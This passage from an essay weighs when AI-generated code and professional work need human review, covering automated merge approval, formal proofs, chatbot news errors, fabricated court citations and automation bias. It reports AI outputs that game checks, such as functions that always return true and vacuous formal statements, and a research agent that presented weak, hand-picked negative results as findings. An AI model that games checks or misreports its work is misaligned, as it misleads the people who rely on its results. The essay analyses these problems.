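The team's policy therefore determines which changes need a person. If the policy is permissive and GitHub's automatic merging is on, a pull request can be merged without anyone touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). In one example from Anthropic, a customer misunderstood a page of documentation. A product manager asked another Claude agent whether a fix was under way, and the agent opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer approved it, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. An error in the correction would have misled some readers until somebody fixed the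 page, which is much less harm than a fault in a payment system could cause.

Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports. The company recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode, before making merges depend on its decision. A team could estimate the agent's error rate during that period by having people closely examine the changes it would have approved.

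Many companies require a second person to approve each change, so that no one can alter the product alone. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number required. A company that wants a person's approval has to require it specifically, for example from the owners of the affected code. A team would also be wise to require a person's approval for any change to the policy file, since an agent's edit there could widen what agents may approve.

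### How Anthropic checks its own code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang describes the team's several layers of checks. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's work reviews the change. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A separate set of agents checks security. An unresolved finding from either review, or a failed test, blocks the merge.

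A classifier then reads the change and assigns it a risk level, which determines how many human approvals it needs. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the process, lists the levels as follows.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind an off switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
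| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can request human review even when the risk level doesn't require it. After a merge, Anthropic's employees usually use the new feature before customers do, and the team can switch many features off without releasing a new version. These off switches reduce L because an error that a team can undo in a minute does less harm than one that stays in the product for a week. The team can therefore accept a higher error rate without adding human review.

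From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later undid fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked them. They also include changes that one or two people approved, so they aren't a success rate for unreviewed code.

The number of reverted changes can also rise while the revert rate falls. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 5%, it undoes 50. If it then merges 2,000 and reverts 3%, it undoes 60. The revert rate is also an imperfect measure of errors, because it would leave out a faulty feature that the team switched off or fixed with a later change, and it would fall if the extra changes were mostly small and safe. The figures are good evidence that the team's process handled twice the volume without an obvious collapse in quality, but they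 can't show how much of that depended on the remaining human approvals.

Two other results suggest how much the automated reviewer misses. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat site, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Those bugs had already escaped the checks in use at the time, so catching a third is a useful gain, but the other two-thirds would still have reached customers. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) criticises Anthropic for using Claude at every stage instead of adding another developer's model, and reports results from his own logs. In 51 cases a different model reviewed a change that Claude had passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). The sample is small, and he may have sought a second review mostly for difficult changes.

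Review also spreads knowledge of the code among the people who work on it. Wang acknowledges this but concentrates on finding faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. It also describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Automation has an advantage here, because no human colleague would tolerate fifty rounds, but someone arriving in the morning may not understand why the code ended up as it did.

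### Keeping people at chosen points

Abnormal, a security company, automates almost every step of fixing a bug except the decision to merge. Its system, Nora, reads customers' bug reports, investigates them, proposes a plan and writes the code, but a person must approve every change to the live product. In one September case, a support engineer reported at 08:48 that a customer's searches were returning no results. Nora suggested three fixes by 09:02 and posted a plan at 12:29. A coding agent then changed two files and added seven tests in under eight minutes. The engineer on call marked the change as ready at 12:38 and approved it at 12:40, and a second engineer approved it at 13:34, with nobody having edited the code. The first approval came so quickly that much of the assurance probably came from the plan and the tests, though the change was small.

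Nora's early results show why Abnormal kept people in charge of merging. In the first pilot, Nora opened 19 pull requests for 13 of 16 bug reports, and none fixed the problem on the first try. At least six of the 16 reports needed no code change, so at least three of the 13 received unnecessary code. Tests are poor at catching this error because unnecessary code can work correctly. Abnormal now has Nora check whether a report calls for new code before it does anything else.

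By October, the system had merged 360 pull requests. The merge rate was between 61% and 82% in the four strongest projects, all run by internal engineering teams, but 18.6% in the project for customer issues, where a product manager first had to clarify most reports. These rates are Abnormal's own figures and don't measure how often the code was wrong. No one ever looked at most of the pull requests that an automatic rule opened. Between June and September, pull requests requested by a person merged 55% of the time with a named assignee and 28% without one. If a company requires human approval but doesn't assign anyone to review, many proposals may go unread.

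The Japanese software company freee wants to choose where people make decisions, an approach it calls a "Selective Dark Factory", after factories so automated that they can run with the lights off. 一色 reports that freee considers the method effective where it has already written down its specifications and business rules. An automated check needs a stated rule to compare the code with, so it would miss an unwritten exception for one old customer that an experienced employee might remember.

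In September 2026, freee had 1.90 times as many pull requests as a year earlier and 3.95 times as many changed lines, so the average pull request was about twice as long. AI generated 89.6% of the code. These company figures cover all of freee's use of AI, not just the factory, and they measure output rather than quality. They show that a policy of human review can become harder to follow even if the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of pull requests.

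### Checking a rewrite against the original

Automated checks are well suited to tasks like Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port should do what the original does, so instead of working out what every result should be, programmers can give both versions the same input and investigate any difference.

Anthropic used this approach when it moved its Messages API, which lets other programs send requests to Claude, from Python to Rust. It checked the new version against the existing one, and teams of Claude agents traced and fixed the differences. This kind of comparison can use an enormous range of inputs, including ones no test author would have thought of. It also makes the "return true" shortcut much harder, because a function that always returns the same answer will soon produce a different result from the original.

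This method can also miss problems. If both versions contain the same bug, their outputs match and the check passes. Two programs can also give identical answers while one uses far more memory or fails under heavy load. For a port to Rust, the compiler provides another automated check by rejecting many common memory errors before the program can run. Programmers can turn off some of that protection in sections marked "unsafe", so those sections are a sensible place for a human reviewer to start.

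None of this helps much with a new feature, because there is no original to compare it with. Somebody has to decide what the right behaviour is.

### Formal proof

Tests and comparisons cover only the inputs that someone tries. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. A formal proof can cover every pair. It is the strongest automated check available, because it derives the result from stated assumptions by fixed logical rules.

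Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs. A person or a language model writes the definitions and the statement to prove, then the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The proof's author doesn't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects faulty arguments, however fluent they are. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms, which are assumed without proof.

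This guarantee could fail if the kernel has a bug, but the kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and people can run a second, independent checker. It could also fail if an author adds a false axiom, which can be used to prove anything, or leaves a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including the one that "sorry" introduces, so software can check for both problems.

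It is harder to ensure that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a company wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and it asks a model to prove that the output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, since an empty list contains nothing out of order, so the proof is valid even though the function is useless. This is the same trick as returning "true", and a better proof checker wouldn't prevent it. The company also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

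Mathematical statements can go wrong more subtly. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0 by convention, so a familiar-looking formula can mean something different there. A theorem may also have conditions that nothing can meet. For example, anyone can prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2. The kernel would correctly accept the proof.

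A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof fills hundreds. The work grows when a theorem relies on many new definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change the theorem's meaning. A second model can help by translating the statement back into ordinary language or looking for trivial cases, but only the person who wanted the result can confirm that the statement matches it.

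OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, only some of which have Lean proofs. For those, a mathematician needs to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the text, that it covers the main result and not just a supporting step, and that the proof uses no unexpected axioms. For the others, which OpenAI has said could contain errors, somebody has to follow the full argument. If confirming a statement took one hour and refereeing a full proof took 40, reviewing the whole release would take 722 hours if every manuscript had a Lean proof and 28,880 hours if none did. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, so a formally correct manuscript may still not deserve publication.

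Formal proof works for software too, but few programs have a complete statement of what they should do. A company could prove that no user without permission can open a file, but it would first have to define "permission" for contractors, shared folders and employees who just left. Writing that definition takes the same judgment a good code reviewer would use, and a mistake in it affects every program that relies on it. Nobody knows how to write such a definition for a program meant to send helpful replies to customers.

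## Factual and professional work: the case for an accountable human reviewer

Nobody can write a formal definition of a good news summary, a sound diagnosis or a useful consultant's report. People who want human review for such work argue that its errors often look correct, that readers act on it without checking, and that no test suite can tell good work from bad. They also want someone to be accountable when the result is wrong.

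### Why the errors are hard to see

A flawed analysis is harder to spot than a faulty program, which often crashes or fails a test, because it has the same headings, tables and confident tone as a sound one. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Google's Gemini answered 12,210 on 4 August. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have passed the answer, because the subtraction is correct, but the total included 1 August, so the answer covers six months and a day.

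Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, describes similar errors in banking, where drafts pass automated scoring but fail a banker's first reading because a claim has no source, a figure doesn't reconcile or the model skipped a step. In May 2026 he tested four models on five banking tasks, using other language models to score the drafts on a scale where 4 means a draft needs minor edits or spot-checks and 5 means it is ready to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 averaged 4.3, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.1 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.2. Bankers might score the drafts differently, but even by these scores, the best models' drafts still needed a quick check on average.

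A fact-checking program can't catch some errors because they aren't false statements. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend credibility to a conspiracy theory through poor context and judgment. Data analysis requires choices about which records to exclude and which groups to compare, so agents that start from the same data can reach different conclusions with equally tidy code.

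Readers don't make up for this, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Clicking may not help much either. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes how Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's news every day for a month. Of the 839 links they gave him, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's description.

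Responsibility is a separate argument for human review, and it would hold even if a model made no more errors than a professional. A doctor or lawyer who signs a document can lose money, reputation or a licence if it is wrong, which gives them a reason to check it and gives an injured person someone to hold responsible. However, this argument supports making someone liable more than it supports having someone read the output. A company could promise to pay for every error in its unread reports, much as a software seller could offer a warranty on code nobody has read. But compensation does little for a patient whose heart attack was missed, and a client may not discover an error in time to claim.

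### News and public information

The best evidence on news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

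Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of bad sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

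The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they compete with these products for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told each assistant to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which may have produced some of the sourcing errors. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first round to 37% in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, when the products that figure describes were a year old. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 found similar problems.

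The error rate also varied a lot by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Answers about fast-moving or disputed stories had the highest error rates. A publisher who applied the 45% average to every question would check too many answers to simple questions and might trust answers to difficult ones too much.

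Two groups tested newer chatbots before the American midterm elections of November 2026 and got results that look contradictory. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports on a study by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models.

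| Test | Systems and date | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Four assistants, May–June 2025 | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| IFPG, in NPR | Seven chatbots, October 2026 | A clear factual error, all election questions | 5.1% |
| IFPG, in NPR | Seven chatbots, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate, questions on how to vote | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, in UA.News | Eight chatbots, before the midterms | At least one factual error | Nearly 40% |

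The two groups asked different questions and may have judged the answers by different standards, but answer length could also explain a large gap. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, independently of each other, an answer with 25 claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, while an answer with three claims has a 6% chance. An error rate per answer is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many claims each answer contains.

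IFPG also estimated that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a mistake that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one case, Claude told a Michigan voter that the registration deadlines were later than they were. Claude was wrong or out of date on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic objected that IFPG had reached Claude through a programming interface, where some safeguards may have been off. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

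Unchecked chatbot answers should be compared with what readers would otherwise use. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. So an unchecked chatbot could leave some readers better informed than a search would. But a newspaper that published the same answers would be replacing edited articles, and few editors would accept a serious accuracy problem in even 5% of their articles.

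### Court filings

The best-known examples of LLM fabrication are nonexistent cases that lawyers have cited in court. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, filed a brief that cited several decisions supporting his case. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. Schwartz had got the cases from ChatGPT. He asked it whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. The lawyers then filed the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

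In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel put much of the blame on the lawyers for standing by the cases after both Avianca and the court had questioned them. If either lawyer had looked up one citation in a legal database before filing, he would probably have discovered the problem in minutes.

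Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about false content from generative AI. It held 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026). Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and repeats a projection of 1,200 to 1,300 for the year. That projection may be too high, because the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters, according to Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026).

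These counts can't be turned into an error rate. A case enters the list only if somebody notices the false content and a court writes about it, and nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. The count could rise because AI use grew, because judges became more suspicious or because the models got worse. Varun Magesh and colleagues did measure a rate, in a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They found that specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false information in 17% to 33% of their answers. They ran the tests in 2024 and included deliberately difficult questions, so the range probably overstates the error rate of today's tools on routine questions.

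The list is more useful for showing what kind of checking would help. Legal Reader reports that of 3,609 errors classified by the company LawDistrict, 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Software can check whether a case exists and whether a quotation appears in it, so it could in principle catch nearly three-quarters of these errors. Hicks describes free tools of this kind from the nonprofit Free Law Project. Somebody has to read the case to catch the remaining quarter. Misdescriptions probably make up a larger share of errors in practice, because a court can spot an invented case much more easily than a subtle misreading.

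About 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer. Requiring professional review of every filing would keep many of them out of court, so a free citation checker seems better for them. But professionals also cite invented cases, as a senior British prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, did in the High Court in 2026, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer (Guardian report, quoted in guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*).

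Judges can do more damage because their drafts become orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court that issued a temporary restraining order against a state law on teaching about diversity. A law clerk had drafted the order with generative AI, and it cited a decision that didn't exist, included made-up passages of the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The district court called the errors clerical and said that nobody should have filed that draft. In October 2026 an appeals court overturned the judge's later injunction and gave the case to another judge. The teachers who had sued therefore lost their injunction because of mistakes in an order they hadn't written.

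### A consultant's report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

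Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. The report had up to 20 errors in 237 pages, or about one every 12 pages, but people know about it because it went wrong, so we can't infer from it how often other consultants' reports contain such errors.

The case offers evidence both for and against relying on an accountable human reviewer. The client recovered money because a named firm had signed a contract, whereas a chatbot's disclaimer would have prevented that. But Deloitte put its name on the report and still delivered it with invented sources, so accountability alone didn't get anyone to check the references. Rudge caught the first error because he knew his colleague's work. A general reader would have had no reason to doubt that the book existed,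 while a program that looked up every title would have flagged it without any knowledge of her work.

### Medical advice

A missed emergency can kill, so even a low error rate can justify review in medicine. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* that February. They wrote 60 patient descriptions across 21 areas of medicine and varied each in 16 ways, for example by adding a relative who played down the symptoms. They collected 960 recommendations about how urgently the patient needed care.

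ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as a stroke, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 960 answers came from only 60 case descriptions, and only some of those were emergencies, so a few difficult cases could account for much of the 52%. Written cases also leave out the conversation in which a real patient might mention a decisive symptom. OpenAI has since released several new models, and the figure shouldn't be applied to them without another test.

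But conversation can make the advice worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain ten medical scenarios and had some of them consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out important details, and some didn't pick the right suggestion from those a model offered. These models are old now, but the gap is a good reason to distrust a medical error rate based on written questions alone. A clinician who reviewed only the model's reply would also miss part of this problem, because the patient may never have mentioned the symptom that mattered.

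### Research

Research seems like a promising field for unreviewed work because agents can already write code and run experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can also answer a research question. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would any submission.

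The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. It had started with ideas much like theirs, but discarded them after trying them on small datasets it had hand-picked or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both runs used less than half of the model budget. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

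The agent had instructions to send its drafts to AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds none of them accepted a paper. An automated check would therefore have stopped both papers from going out. The AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, but the agent responded poorly, adding caveats to its existing results when it needed to start again with a better design.

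Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that blind peer review has a worse one, since a developer can submit many generated papers and announce only the acceptances. This selection hides the failures, as it does with generated images. The test is also strict, because a result can be too weak for NeurIPS and still help the researcher who asked for it.

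Work on automating systematic reviews shows a similar gap between useful and good enough. In these reviews, researchers collect and assess all the studies on a question, often to guide medical treatment. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) examined 888 papers about automating parts of this process. Of the papers that used LLMs, 118 gave a purely positive assessment, but 52% of those still reported that the system was not reliable enough or did not perform well enough for its job. Among the papers with mixed or negative assessments, 79% reported this.

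These are opinions from the papers, many of which used models from 2024 or earlier, and Zabaleta and Lin didn't retest anything. But their distinction between a useful tool and one that is adequate for delegation matters here. A program that screens 10,000 abstracts may save weeks of work and still wrongly exclude a trial that would have changed the conclusion. Readers of the finished review wouldn't see the missing trial, so a reviewer has to look at a sample of what the program rejected, as well as what it kept.

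### How organisations check agents

Most organisations that use agents for professional work seem to supervise them closely. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 74%, experts, operators or users checked whether the output was correct.

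The 74% comes from only 31 answers. Even if those were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, and 52% said they used a language model as a judge. The figure therefore shows that human checking is common, but not that every output gets it. Some of the checking happens while a team develops the agent, and some happens in use, when a person approves each action.

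The interviews show why people remain involved. Programmers who build coding agents can check the code by compiling it and running tests, but a team whose agent helps doctors obtain insurance approval learned of its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Every team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Other teams limited the harm an error could do, for example by letting an agent write a report about a fault but not touch the live system. About half of the systems served a company's own employees, who can spot mistakes more easily than customers can, and the mistakes they miss do less harm to the company.

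Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and studied systems that had been deployed, so their results can't show what happened to companies that skipped review. The results also don't prove that review was necessary, because a cautious company may keep a reviewer it no longer needs. The teams that named their models mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, all since superseded, and some teams may have loosened their controls since then.

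### What the law requires

The law requires less human review than people often assume. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is an automatic loan refusal. The GDPR allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

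A company can't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on everything. European data protection authorities say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But the article covers decisions about individuals, so a company can publish a market analysis that no one has reviewed without breaching it.

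Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers have to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, but two people must confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

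Another part of the Act, Article 50, gives publishers a reason to have AI-generated text reviewed but doesn't require it. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Lawyers have stricter duties. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule predates ChatGPT by decades, and Castel used it against Mata's lawyers. Some courts now state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can use software to find invented cases,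 but remains responsible for any it misses.

### When models match professionals

The main counterargument is that models now do many professional tasks about as well as professionals. OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's result with a human's without knowing which was which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

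These results make it hard to insist on checking the model's work if an employer would use the professional's version without checking it. But many employers would check the professional's version too, as when a partner reads a junior lawyer's brief or an editor reads a reporter's article. A model that matches a professional may therefore still need the same review as the professional.

Graders' preferences also don't measure error rates, because a grader may prefer a clear, well-formatted report with one wrong figure to a clumsy one that is entirely correct. The tasks came with full instructions and the necessary files, whereas professionals often have to work out what a client needs and notice that a document is missing. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to those conditions and got much worse results. OpenAI also ran GDPval on its own models, although the model that led at launch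 came from a competitor.

The severity of the failures matters more for review than the win rate. When graders re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing answers, they called about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so this suggests a catastrophic answer in just under 2% of tasks. Professionals make disastrous errors too, and without a comparable rate for them, this figure cannot show that the model is riskier.

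We can roughly apply the break-even rule using OpenAI's estimates of time and cost. A professional needed almost seven hours to do the average task and just under two hours, or about $86, to review a model's attempt. If 2% of the attempts are catastrophic and the reviewer catches 70% of those, review pays when such an error would cost more than about $6,100. The worst error in many internal memos would cost less than that, while in most medical or legal advice it would cost much more. If only 0.5% of the attempts were catastrophic, the threshold would rise to about $24,600. More routine work could therefore skip review with a better model, but a task whose worst error would cost a million dollars would still need it.

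## The case that human review misses too many errors

Those thresholds are based on a reviewer who catches 70% of the catastrophic errors. Critics of human review think the real figure is often much lower, so requiring a person's approval may reassure a company without protecting it much. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors misses two, while one who catches 30% misses 14. The company can't tell the difference from its approval records, because a person has approved every released output in both cases.

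A weak reviewer can be worse than none if other people become less careful. Suppose customers would catch half of the 20 errors themselves if they knew nobody had checked, leaving ten. If they stop looking because a reviewer who catches 30% of errors has approved the outputs, 14 remain.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor who prescribes a suggested drug despite an allergy in the patient's record makes an error of commission. If the model's summary leaves out the allergy and the doctor doesn't look for it, the doctor makes an error of omission. Omissions are hard to find by reading the summary because nothing in it is false.

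*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military that traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention. People often have good reason to pay less attention to a system that is usually right, so improving a model can lead its reviewer to catch a smaller share of its errors. If a new model cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, and the reviewer therefore catches 30% of errors instead of 70%, uncaught errors rise from six to seven per 1,000 outputs.

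People miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a legal summary is different from searching an image, but a reviewer who has approved 200 correct summaries in a row probably expects the next one to be correct too.

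Fluent output may also hide faults. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. Technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own employees' code at review, and the AI code passed quickly because it read well. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording worsens automation bias.

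Automation bias can be severe even when the output is only a rating, with no persuasive wording. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

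Sometimes there is too much to read. The Indian Express' *The big bang*, a reprinted *New York Times* report, describes a financial company that went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after adopting the coding tool Cursor, and built up a backlog of a million lines to review. The figures come from the head of a security start-up that was working with the company. SmartBear, which sells review software, recommended reviewing fewer than 300 lines an hour after a 2006 study of code review at Cisco. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing the company's monthly output would have taken about half of one person's time before Cursor and would take about five people working full time after it.

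Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to judge the output. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* argues that doctors who only correct generated notes will get less practice at diagnosing patients. The evidence for this is still thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* says many of the warnings about trainees come from surveys and opinion pieces. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues offers more direct evidence, though it concerned image-recognition software. Before four Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall.

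### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss only if they know where the errors are, so some plant errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in it had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For 22 of them, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

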